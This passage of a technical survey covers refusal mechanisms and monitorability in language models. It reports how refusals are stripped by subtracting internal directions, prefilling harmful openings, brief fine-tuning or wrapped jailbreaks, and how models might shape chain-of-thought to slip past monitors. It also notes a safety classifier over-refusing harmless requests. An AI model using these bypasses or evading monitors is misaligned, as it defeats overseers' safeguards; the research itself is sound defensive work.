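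Later work casts doubt on whether these experts contain the refusal mechanism. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) suppressed refusals in three expert models by subtracting a vector from the residual stream, which also works on dense models (those without experts). The models then gave harmful answers to 66% to 94% of requests. A vector computed from a single expert's output achieved 78% of that effect on average, so individual experts carry a substantial refusal signal. But choosing experts by how much their activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts worked better than choosing at random in only one of the three models.

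Part of the refusal signal also bypasses the experts. Marbut and colleagues tested expert vectors restricted to the same layer and token position as the full vector. These recovered 76% of the full vector's effect without a system prompt, but less than half when a system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests. Refusals that depend on an operator's instructions may rely more on attention, which carries those instructions to later tokens.

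In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) forced tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B through chosen experts to test what routing can change, using random experts as a control. When they sent a colon in code through the experts that normally handle the colon in a clock time, digits rose from 9% to 79% of the output, while random experts produced 2%. Experts associated with religion made religious words seven times as likely as random experts did, but the words remained unlikely and the text hardly changed.

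Forcing only the first four tokens still produced 60% digits, probably because each digit makes another more likely. Refusals may work similarly, since a reply that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal. Fayyaz and colleagues found that the word "Sorry" activated 45 of the 50 experts most associated with safe answers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some "safety experts" may therefore specialize in the wording of refusals rather than in recognizing harm. The evidence suggests that a small share of experts can have a disproportionate effect on refusals, but it doesn't show that refusal behavior is confined to them.

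### A weak point and a place to intervene

If a few experts matter this much, someone who controls the routing can weaken refusals without retraining the model. Direct control requires access to the weights or the serving software, which users of a hosted model don't have. They can still affect routing through their prompts, and SAFEx found that jailbreaks changed which experts were most active. The change in routing may not be why the jailbreaks succeeded, because rewording a request also changes the vectors that the experts process.

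The same concentration could help developers know where to look for a problem and which parts to reinforce. Fayyaz and colleagues point out that logging the selected experts adds almost no overhead, because the router has to select them anyway. SAFEx trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts from the outputs of single experts. The classifiers worked better with experts that were active for both plain and jailbroken harmful requests than with randomly chosen experts nearby.

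However, a monitor that uses only the routes would probably raise many false alarms. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured how differently pairs of requests used the experts, on a scale where 0 means identical routing. Harmful and harmless requests with the same topic and structure differed by 0.10 on average, while randomly paired requests differed by about 0.23. Routing therefore reflects a request's topic more than its intent, and a monitor might not distinguish a question about treating a poisoning from one about carrying it out.

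Routing can also interfere with other ways of controlling a model from inside, such as adding a vector to the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues tried four methods that do this, and on Mixtral the methods succeeded only 9.5% of the time on average. When they kept the original routing fixed, the rate rose to 51.8%. The added vector had apparently changed which experts the tokens went to, as well as what those experts received.

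Their solution removes the part of the vector that affects the router's scores. If R is the router's matrix, the remaining change δ satisfies

Rδ = 0

For example, if a router responded only to the first coordinate, the method would turn a change of (3, 4) into (0, 4). It also corrects for routing changes in later layers. Across six models, it raised average accuracy on a truthfulness test from 41.0% to 58.6%.

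### Protecting safe behavior

Fine-tuning a model, even on harmless data, can change how it routes harmful requests. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) observed this drift in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* and found that greater drift was associated with more harmful answers. Their defense, SafeMoE, penalizes changes in the routing of 100 harmful instructions during fine-tuning.

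In one test, training OLMoE, a small open model, on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples raised the share of harmful responses from 0% to 62%, but only to 5% with the penalty. The penalty slightly lowered the summary score, from 49.3 to 48.9, and made training take about 2% longer. It was less effective when the task was writing database queries, leaving 17% of responses harmful. The penalty may work partly by preserving the internal vectors that the router takes as input, so its success doesn't prove that the change in routing caused the harm.

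Keeping the routing unchanged doesn't make an unsafe expert safe. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that ordinary safety training can teach the router to avoid unsafe experts without changing how those experts behave. In their tests, much of the apparent safety gain disappeared when they restored the original routing.

Their method, RASA, freezes the router and trains the experts that successful jailbreaks activate unusually often, so that refusal training reaches experts the router might otherwise bypass. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to route jailbroken requests like their plain versions. Liang and colleagues report near-perfect protection against the single-turn jailbreaks they tested, with general abilities preserved. Without the router step, the rate at which OLMoE refused harmless requests rose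 by 0.12 in one test.

A prompt can't make the router skip shared experts, so another defense is to add safety training to them. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) did this in four models, training only the shared experts and changing at most 0.25% of the parameters. This reduced attack success by up to 60% and lowered average performance on five capability tests by at most 1.4%. Combining this training with a defense that protects the router reduced attack success to 4.8%, less than a fifth of the rate with the router defense alone.

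SEAL makes safety less dependent on routing, but someone with the weights could still remove the safety behavior by altering the shared experts too. SEAL also can't help models without shared experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### Are expert models less safe than dense ones?

None of these studies shows in a matched comparison that expert models are less safe than dense ones. The closest comparison is in SAFEx, where jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate from 93.6% to 45.2% in the expert model Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 92.6% to 64.8% in the dense model Qwen3-32B. The two models are similar in total size, but the dense model uses about ten times as many parameters for each token. They may also differ in post-training, which strongly affects refusals.

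A fair test would compare an expert model with two dense models, one with the same number of active parameters and one with the same total number, after giving all three the same training data and safety training. Without such a test, routing is plausibly an additional weakness, but it has not been shown to make behavior worse overall. Engineers can also remove refusals from dense models, and expert models may be easier to oversee because they probably have less serial depth.

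### Outputs that depend on other requests

Servers process many users' requests together in batches. The same prompt can produce different text depending on the batch, even when the software always picks the most probable token. This makes failures harder to reproduce.

The difference usually starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model's numerical kernels, the small programs that do its arithmetic, may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identifies changing server load, which changes the batch size, as the main reason nearly all language model services give varying outputs (quoted in Willison, 2025).

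This happens in dense models too, but a router can amplify it. In the four-expert example, B's score was 0.001 higher than C's, so a rounding error of 0.002 could reverse their order. If C outputs (2, 0), that reversal would change the layer's output from (0.73, 0.54) to about (1.27, 0). *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) distinguishes numerical effects, which create the small differences, from top-k selection, which can turn them into a different choice of experts. In systems that limit how many tokens an expert accepts per batch, routing can also make one user's output depend directly on other users' tokens, because those tokens can take up the available places.

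A changed route often matters less than this example suggests. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) compared a layer's outputs when different experts were selected. The experts that replaced one another had very different outputs, but the combined outputs had average cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The study compared routes before and after merging models, which is a larger disturbance than a rounding error.

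There is little direct evidence that expert models' outputs vary more than those of dense models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* ran one prompt in five batch contexts and got two distinct answers from the dense Qwen3-8B and four from the expert model Qwen3-30B-A3B. When it repeated the test five times, the counts fell to one for the dense model and two for the expert model. The models differ in more than routing, so these counts can't show how much the router contributed.

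If an agent deletes a file after misreading an instruction, an investigator who reruns the same prompt might get an output that diverges at one early token and never reaches the deletion. A rerun without the deletion therefore doesn't show that the original report was wrong or that a fix worked.

Kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size solve most of this problem, including for the router, which then receives the same vectors each time. But these kernels are slower. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a drop in throughput of up to 52% for dense Llama 3 models in one serving system's deterministic mode. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed reproducible output slowed the whole batch and cut throughput by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why operators mostly reserve deterministic inference for debugging and verification. An investigator with a reproducible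 test system may therefore still be unable to recreate an incident from the ordinary service, where the original batch affected the output.

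## What changes as models grow

The term "scaling" covers several changes to a model that affect control in different ways. One is adding experts, which increases the number of parameters but not the number of layers. Another is looping, which increases effective depth while using the same parameters.

In a standard Transformer, a layer whose vectors have length D has about 12D² parameters. Attention accounts for 4D² (the query, key and value matrices, plus one that combines the heads' outputs), and a feed-forward network that widens the vector fourfold accounts for 8D². With L layers, and leaving out the embedding table, the total is about

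12 L D²

A model with 40 layers and a width of 8,192 has about 32 billion parameters, as does one with 160 layers and a width of 4,096. The deeper model can do nearly four times as many sequential steps in a forward pass, because extra width adds very little serial depth. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out.

Developers can also use more training text or more reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Both change the weights but not the operations the network performs. Letting a model reason longer before it answers changes neither the weights nor the operations, because the same network runs more passes. A new release usually combines several of these changes, so researchers can't tell from a trend across releases which one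 mattered.

### Perplexity as a common measure

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th token of a text with N tokens, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, meaning it was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Pretraining reduces the exponent in the formula, called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss.

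In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki regards pretraining as training a compressor. A token to which the model gave probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to store, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. Perplexity combines the effects of more parameters, more data and better designs in one number, and developers can measure it before post-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate and quotes an argument for preferring it to training compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a count of operations would miss.

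OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that this log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose 2% a year until February 2026 and 17% a year afterward.

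To compare perplexity fairly between companies' models, researchers need to use the same text and correct for the tokenizer, because a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves the model with fewer but harder predictions. The choice of text may matter less than critics of OpenAI's code-based figures suspected. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that perplexities on code, web text and other material correlated strongly across 19 open-weight reasoning models.

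A bigger limitation is that perplexity leaves out post-training. Ivanov fitted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points per year, about half the 13.3 points per year gained by the best open-weight models. If the trend also holds for closed models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. In principle, a very capable model could even have infinite perplexity, for example because it never outputs the letter Z.

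### No-CoT capability and CoT controllability

Lower perplexity may make a model harder to oversee, because a better predictor may need less written reasoning. Pachocki and 14 coauthors at OpenAI examined this in their November 2026 lifecycle study, which covers pretraining, architecture, RL and training on model-generated data. They measured two proxies for monitorability, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning need not leave a record of how it did so, and a model that can shape its reasoning text might leave out what a monitor is looking for.

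Lower base-model perplexity and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought (CoT). RL and model-generated data could increase CoT controllability. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their CoTs as they become more intelligent.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower base perplexity can do more without written reasoning after fine-tuning. The post calls on all leading AI companies to publish how their models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizon, as OpenAI has done. A time horizon expresses ability as the length of the tasks a model can complete, in the time a skilled person would need.

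The lifecycle study describes both measures as imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, as current models often do. Shaping text on request also differs from concealing a goal. If both proxies rise, we should expect monitoring to get harder, but the proxies don't measure how many more harmful actions a monitor would miss.

OpenAI's earlier *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) examined CoT controllability in much more detail, using more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write it only in lowercase letters or to avoid certain words relevant to the problem. The 13 models tested complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking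 it.

Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. An automated search for better prompts also raised scores on the instructions used in the search, but the gains mostly didn't carry over to new types of instruction.

In two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, though the effect tapered off at larger sizes. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer. RL also reduced control. The control score of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math fell by more than a factor of ten during training.

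This seems to conflict with the November finding that RL can increase CoT controllability. Both results could be right if the effect depends on what the training rewards. RL on math problems rewards correct answers and gives a model no practice in following instructions about its reasoning. A broader mix of tasks might include such practice, and model-generated data could include examples of reasoning that follows instructions. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, and according to OpenAI's March study, nobody yet understands why controllability is low.

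The scoring may also explain some of the March result, because a longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to slip. If a model follows an instruction in 99% of its sentences and one slip counts as a failure, it passes 37% of the time with 100 sentences but less than 1% of the time with 500. RL often makes reasoning longer, so it could lower the score even if the model's control over each sentence stayed the same. A model trying to hide something throughout a long chain of thought would face the same difficulty, so the lower score is still somewhat reassuring, though less so if the model only has to leave out one incriminating sentence.

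### Using a smaller model that reasons longer

If larger models can do more of their reasoning internally, a developer could instead use a smaller model and let it write out more of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this tradeoff on a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. All were then trained with RL on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared how easy equally capable models were to monitor.

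The monitorability tests included 24 environments. In some, the researchers changed the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the chain of thought why the model's behavior had changed. In others, the monitor had to identify which steps the model took to solve a problem, or predict a property of its output, such as whether it had cheated. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper, scores the results by

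true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of the relevant cases and correctly clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it never clears anything.

In general, a smaller model at high reasoning effort could come close to the capability of a larger model at low effort and was easier to monitor. However, the smaller model has to write many more tokens, and it may still be slightly less capable than the larger one would be with the same extra compute. OpenAI calls this drawback a monitorability tax.

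Suppose a model needs about two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. A model with 20 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens uses 4 × 10¹⁴, twice as many. The smaller model's answer may also take longer to arrive, which OpenAI did not take into account.

This is closer to a matched comparison than most evidence about large models. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was clearly off the trend, so chance differences between training runs may be substantial. OpenAI also measured capability only in mathematics, science and coding, the subjects of the RL tasks, and the trade-off may be worse in other subjects. The larger models were both deeper and wider, so we can't tell from this experiment whether depth or parameter count made them harder to monitor. If depth is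 responsible, a developer might avoid much of this problem by making models wider instead of deeper.

Developers can also get more text to monitor by asking a model follow-up questions after it has answered. OpenAI did this with the original reasoning still in context, asking, for example, whether the model had used the hint. This improved monitoring, especially when the model had at first reasoned only briefly. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the follow-up answer and not the reasoning behind it, which suggests that the reasoning revealed more than the answer did. These results are preliminary, but the method uses extra compute only for cases that someone wants to inspect.

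### Separating capability from architecture

A model may write down less of its reasoning because it has greater serial depth, but also because it is stronger. Raschka (2026) suggests in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs less scratch space whether or not it loops.

An architectural change may help a model predict text better, which improves many abilities at once, or it may let the model do more silent reasoning at the same level of prediction. Comparing models with the same perplexity can partly separate these effects. If a looped model and an ordinary one have the same perplexity and post-training, but the looped one solves longer problems without a chain of thought, the extra ability probably comes from the architecture. The small arithmetic experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that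 such an effect is possible, because looping improved calculation without written steps far more than separate layers did with about as much compute. The experiment didn't measure the size of the effect in a commercial model.

Training affects monitorability too. In a 2025 study, OpenAI tracked two of its largest RL runs and found that monitorability rose in the early steps and changed little afterwards. This is more direct evidence than a proxy, but two runs from 2025 may not represent the much larger runs of 2026.

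More recent models seem harder to oversee. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that monitoring depends on during the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models. Many of these properties weakened, some faster than the researchers had expected. This trend across releases is concerning, but it isn't evidence against any particular design.

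Some of the loss may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of post-training that rewards a model when its chain of thought C is informative about its output Y. They use mutual information, which is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and H(Y | C) is what remains after reading the chain of thought. Suppose a model approves half of all requests. If its reasoning always makes the decision clear, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the reasoning reads the same either way, it is 0.

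The training requires no monitor, so it does not directly teach the model to fool one. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had become less informative after earlier training that compressed it, taught the model to evade a monitor, or used synthetic documents. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. None of these changes required a new architecture, so size may not be the only reason, or even the main one, that a larger model is harder to monitor.

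### Failures that shrink, persist or grow

Scale reduces some of the failures described earlier much more than others. Newer models have lost most of the position bias in simple retrieval, but their capacity for exact counting has hardly improved.

A model's resistance to attack depends on the type of attack. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) compared plain harmful requests with wrapped versions designed to get around refusals. The success rate for plain requests fell steeply with model size, to between 1.8% and 3.4% for most of the large models. Wrapping a request multiplied its odds of success by 5.7 to 18.1 across all twelve models. There was only weak evidence that this effect was larger in small models.

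Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so the effect of a given multiplier on the success rate depends heavily on the starting rate. Suppose wrapping a request multiplies its odds of success by 8. If plain requests succeed 20% of the time on a small model, wrapped ones would succeed 67% of the time. On a large model, a rate of 2.5% would rise to 17%. The large model is still safer, but a developer who tested only plain requests would greatly underestimate the risk for both.

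Size is an even less reliable guide to a model's vulnerability when an attacker optimizes the prompt. *JailBound* (2026) found that the success of such attacks did not change steadily with size within a model family. It peaked at 14 billion parameters in Qwen2.5, 9 billion in Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Gemma. The paper suggests that scale, architecture and alignment training may interact, and it warns against interpreting the peaks as a capacity threshold.

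Larger models can also be worse at ignoring stray instructions. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on tasks whose reference text contained distracting instructions. When the models answered without written reasoning, the average pass rate fell from 66.0% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% for the one with 235 billion. The decline appeared in all three prompt formats.

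This is compatible with Balp-Straffon and colleagues' finding that larger Gemma 4 models deferred more to the system prompt. A model that gets better at noticing and carrying out instructions could follow the system prompt more faithfully and also be more likely to act on a command in a document, unless its training taught it to tell the two apart. A small model may pass some of these tests simply because it fails to notice or carry out the distracting command.

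The largest Qwen3 model is a mixture of experts and the smallest is dense, so the endpoints of this trend differ in architecture as well as size. The paper reports that written reasoning helped the larger mixture-of-experts models more consistently, and it suggests that their architecture helps them filter distractions. There are no dense models of the same size and training to compare them with, so the benefit could equally come from scale.

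As language models grow, false statements can become rarer overall even as accuracy falls more over the course of a long answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) distinguishes between what a model gets wrong from the start and the accuracy it loses as an answer continues. Across the model families and tests, scaling shrank the initial knowledge gap by up to a factor of 7 but increased the loss of accuracy within answers by up to a factor of 39. The paper attributes the added errors to how a model commits to one of several candidates, even when it already ranks them correctly. Once a wrong statement is in the text, the model continues from it.

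The factor of 39 overstates the problem. On one test, only 8.7% of the smallest Qwen3 model's claims had factual support, so it had very little accuracy to lose. Its measured loss was 1.6%, with a margin of error of 1.8 points, and dividing by a number that close to zero can produce a very large ratio. A larger model can lose much more accuracy over an answer and still be right more often than a smaller one. The practical danger is that readers who see a correct beginning may trust the rest too much.

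Large models also sometimes fail on problems that smaller ones solve. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Small models were more accurate on 115 of the problems, or 7.7%, by an average of 44.2 percentage points. When asked for brief answers to these problems, the large models were 26.3 points more accurate than before, and the gap shrank to 14.8 points.

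Some of the narrowing may be due to chance, because the researchers picked the problems on which large models had done unusually badly, and such results tend to improve on a second try. But a gain of 26 points suggests that the large models could often solve these problems and that reasoning at length led them to wrong answers. Asking for brevity is an easy fix, but it leaves a monitor with less reasoning to read.

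## Control through internal directions and built-in switches

When a model writes little reasoning, a monitor can still read the vectors inside it. The residual stream makes this fairly easy, because each layer only adds to it and what a layer writes usually stays there. Later layers read the stream by matrix multiplication, which takes its dot products with trained vectors. If a layer marks a harmful request by writing a vector in a particular direction, a later layer or an engineer can detect the mark with one dot product.

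A linear probe does this for a token's vector h, using a trained vector w and a constant b:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The sigmoid σ turns the result into a probability, for example that the request is harmful. The role probes that Ye and colleagues used on prompt injection work on the same principle. A steering vector uses a direction to change the model rather than to read it.

### Deriving a steering vector

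Suppose that h is the sum of a request's content and, if the model is going to refuse, a fixed vector d. An engineer can estimate d by recording h at the same layer for many refused and many answered requests. If the content averages out to the same vector in both groups, subtracting the averages leaves only d:

v = mean(h for refused requests) − mean(h for answered requests)

To steer the model, the engineer adds a multiple of v while the model runs:

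h ← h + αv

A positive α pushes toward refusal, and a negative α pushes away from it. If the two groups also differ in topic or length, v will include that difference.

In a two-dimensional example, the averages might be (4, 3) for refused requests and (1, −1) for answered ones. Then v is (3, 4), which has length 5 and unit vector (0.6, 0.8). Dot products with this unit vector give 4.8 for the refused average and −0.2 for the answered one, so a simple probe could set its threshold halfway between them, at 2.3. A new request with h = (2, 1) scores 2, just below the threshold, so the probe classes it as answered. Adding v moves it to (5, 5), which scores 7. The request's component along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v, is 1 both before and after, so steering changed only the intended property.

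An engineer can also remove the direction from h by subtracting the part of h that lies along it. Here that gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0.

Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that changing one internal direction could control whether a model refuses requests. The finding helped both people who study safety mechanisms and people who want to disable them. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) point out that an adversary can selectively remove such components. Marbut and colleagues did much the same to mixture-of-experts models. Removing these components, like overriding a router, requires access to the model's weights or serving software.

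*Persona Vectors* (2025) extended the approach to character traits, such as a tendency to flatter the user. The same direction can be used both to monitor a trait and to control it.

### Reliability and side effects

Steering often works less well than the two-dimensional example suggests. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that early optimism about steering has faded, because the effect of a steering vector varies with the concept, the prompt template, the dataset and the layer. A vector that works on the examples used to build it may also fail on somewhat different ones.

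*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces much of the problem to pairs of examples whose differences point in different directions. If the differences for two pairs are (3, 4) and (3, −4), their average is (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with each of them. Steering worked better when the individual differences lined up with the average, while variation in their length mattered less. An engineer can check how well they line up before using a vector.

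The side effects of steering are harder to predict. Signals in the residual stream share dimensions, so their directions can overlap. If the directions for refusal and for a formal tone have a cosine similarity of 0.3, a step of 5 along one is also a step of 1.5 along the other. Later layers also respond to the changed stream, not necessarily in proportion to the change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites work in which steering for a harmless purpose made jailbreaks more likely. A developer who steers a model toward shorter answers should therefore test again whether it refuses harmful requests.

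### Does architecture determine what a probe can read?

A probe can only find a signal that training has left in readable form. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) studied how well probes could detect a model's poor next-token predictions. A low top probability in the model's output already suggests an uncertain prediction, so Carmichael measured the correlation between a probe's score and the model's error after controlling for that probability and for the length of the internal vector.

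In the smallest GPT-2 model, the controls reduced the correlation from 0.51 to 0.29. Across 14 models, the controls removed an average of 60% of the correlation. Much of what a probe seems to detect about errors may therefore already be visible in the output.

The best evidence about architecture comes from Pythia, a suite of models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer and type of optimizer.

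| Model | Layers | Heads | Correlation after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 |

Only the models with 24 layers and 16 heads fell below 0.15, the level at which Carmichael considers the signal lost. A second 1.4B model, trained on a version of the text without duplicates, scored 0.100. More complex probes and probes at other layers didn't recover the signal.

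These models could represent the signal, however. After 256 training steps, the 1.4B model scored 0.297, about the same as the 1B model's 0.315. Further training erased the signal in the 1.4B model while its predictions kept improving. It finished with a lower perplexity than the 1B model (18.4 against 20.6), so a developer who tracked only perplexity would not have noticed that the signal was gone.

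The evidence still doesn't fully support the title. Depth and number of heads changed together, and the learning rate and batch size varied with model size, so the suite can't isolate a cause. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, heads and dimensions but scored 0.313 and 0.093, so training evidently matters too. Carmichael tested no model with more than 32 billion parameters.

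The practical gain was also modest. When the GPT-2 probe and a confidence monitor each flagged 10% of tokens, the errors that only the probe caught made up 10.8% of all errors, compared with 8.1% for random flagging. The probes performed close to chance on fluent falsehoods from a truthfulness test. A probe for a different signal, such as harmful intent, might do better or worse in the same models.

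### Shallow safety alignment

Ordinary safety training also changes a model's internal activity, but the change often affects mainly the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues call this "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024).

Researchers gave 330 harmful requests to base models. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced Gemma 7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have already learned that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training can achieve most of its apparent effect by making a few opening words more likely.

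To check whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers. They used the KL divergence

Σ p ln(p / q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to each possible next token. Suppose the only options are "I" and "Sure". If the chat model gives them 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76. If the models agree, it is 0. The measured divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

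This explains why a chat model that would normally refuse a request may carry it out if its answer already begins with a few harmful words. With enough such words in place, the chat models gave harmful answers more than half the time. Fine-tuning also undid the safety training quickly. Six steps on 100 harmful examples raised the harmful response rate of Llama 2 7B Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most for the opening tokens of its answers.

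In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute the shortcut to how next-token training works. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, training pushes that token's score up with a strength of 1 − p. The first word of a refusal might start with a probability of 0.05 and get a push of 0.95, while a later word that the model already predicts with a probability of 0.95 gets a push of only 0.05.

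Their proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In the two Llama models they measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. Later tokens would then still get a sizable training signal, so this is probably only part of the explanation. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens get a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction. Qi and colleagues also point to the data, because people rarely write examples in which someone begins to comply and then refuses.

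None of these explanations is specific to attention or the residual stream. Training a recurrent model to predict the next token would create the same incentive, so shallow alignment seems to result mainly from the training method.

Better training helps. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals. This extended the effect of safety training further into the answer and often made the model more resistant to common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that its staged method suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers more strongly than standard preference training, with average suppression of 9.0 instead of 3.3 between positions 20 and 100. *SAVeR²* (2026) also reports a large, sustained change in reasoning models on safety data, but little change on general data.

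*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models' safety alignment as shallow. In its method, the model assesses the conversation and commits to a written decision before replying. Overwriting that decision made replies safer in some cases and less safe in others. The decision therefore works as a readable switch, though anyone who can edit the model's output could flip it.

A model may also contain an internal signal that an answer is harmful even when that signal doesn't change its output. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tag that opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer and read the model's internal vector there. A linear classifier separated harmful answers from harmless ones far better at the inserted tag than at the last word of the answer, and it did so more accurately as the answer got longer. Shallow training of the output can thus leave a strong internal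 signal that a monitor could use.

### An explicit safety bit

Instead of searching a finished model for a useful direction, developers can build a control into it. Feng and colleagues added a safety bit to Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters. Halfway up the stack, a new module reads the whole prompt and computes a safety score z. The bit is

s = 1 if z > 0, and s = 0 otherwise

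The layers above receive the bit through an added attention step. A value of 1 means "help" and a value of 0 means "refuse".

In the first stage of training, the module learned to classify 36,000 prompts as safe or unsafe. In the second, the researchers paired each of 9,000 ordinary prompts with a helpful answer when s was 1 and a refusal when s was 0. Because the prompt was the same in both cases, the upper layers could select the correct answer only by using the bit.

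The table shows results on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, in percent.

| Version | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8 | 42.0 |
| Bit set to "help" by hand | 95.2 | 39.0 |
| Bit set to "refuse" by hand | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Bit set by the model | 32.8 | 99.5 |

The switch works very well, but the classifier that sets it causes far too many refusals of harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. An operator can see that the switch caused the refusal but not why the classifier set it that way.

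The average success rate across three sets of attacks fell from 24.1% to about 2.2%. Feng and colleagues' abstract gives a range of 0 to 0.7%, but this leaves out one type of attack that succeeded 18.6% to 20.4% of the time. That type succeeded only 5.8% of the time against an ordinary fine-tuned model. That model had trained only on the helpful answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the bit works better than conventional safety training with the same unsafe prompts.

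The bit also weakened other abilities. Accuracy fell from 36.1% to 24.0% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and from 46.2% to 41.7% on the knowledge test MMLU. The training data contained no mathematics, which may account for some of the loss.

Anyone who can set the bit can turn off the added protection. This mostly restores the original model's behavior, so the model becomes only as dangerous as it was before. A user who only writes prompts can't set the bit directly but can try to mislead the classifier. An operator could also misuse the bit to make the model refuse legitimate requests.

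### Weight-sparse Transformers

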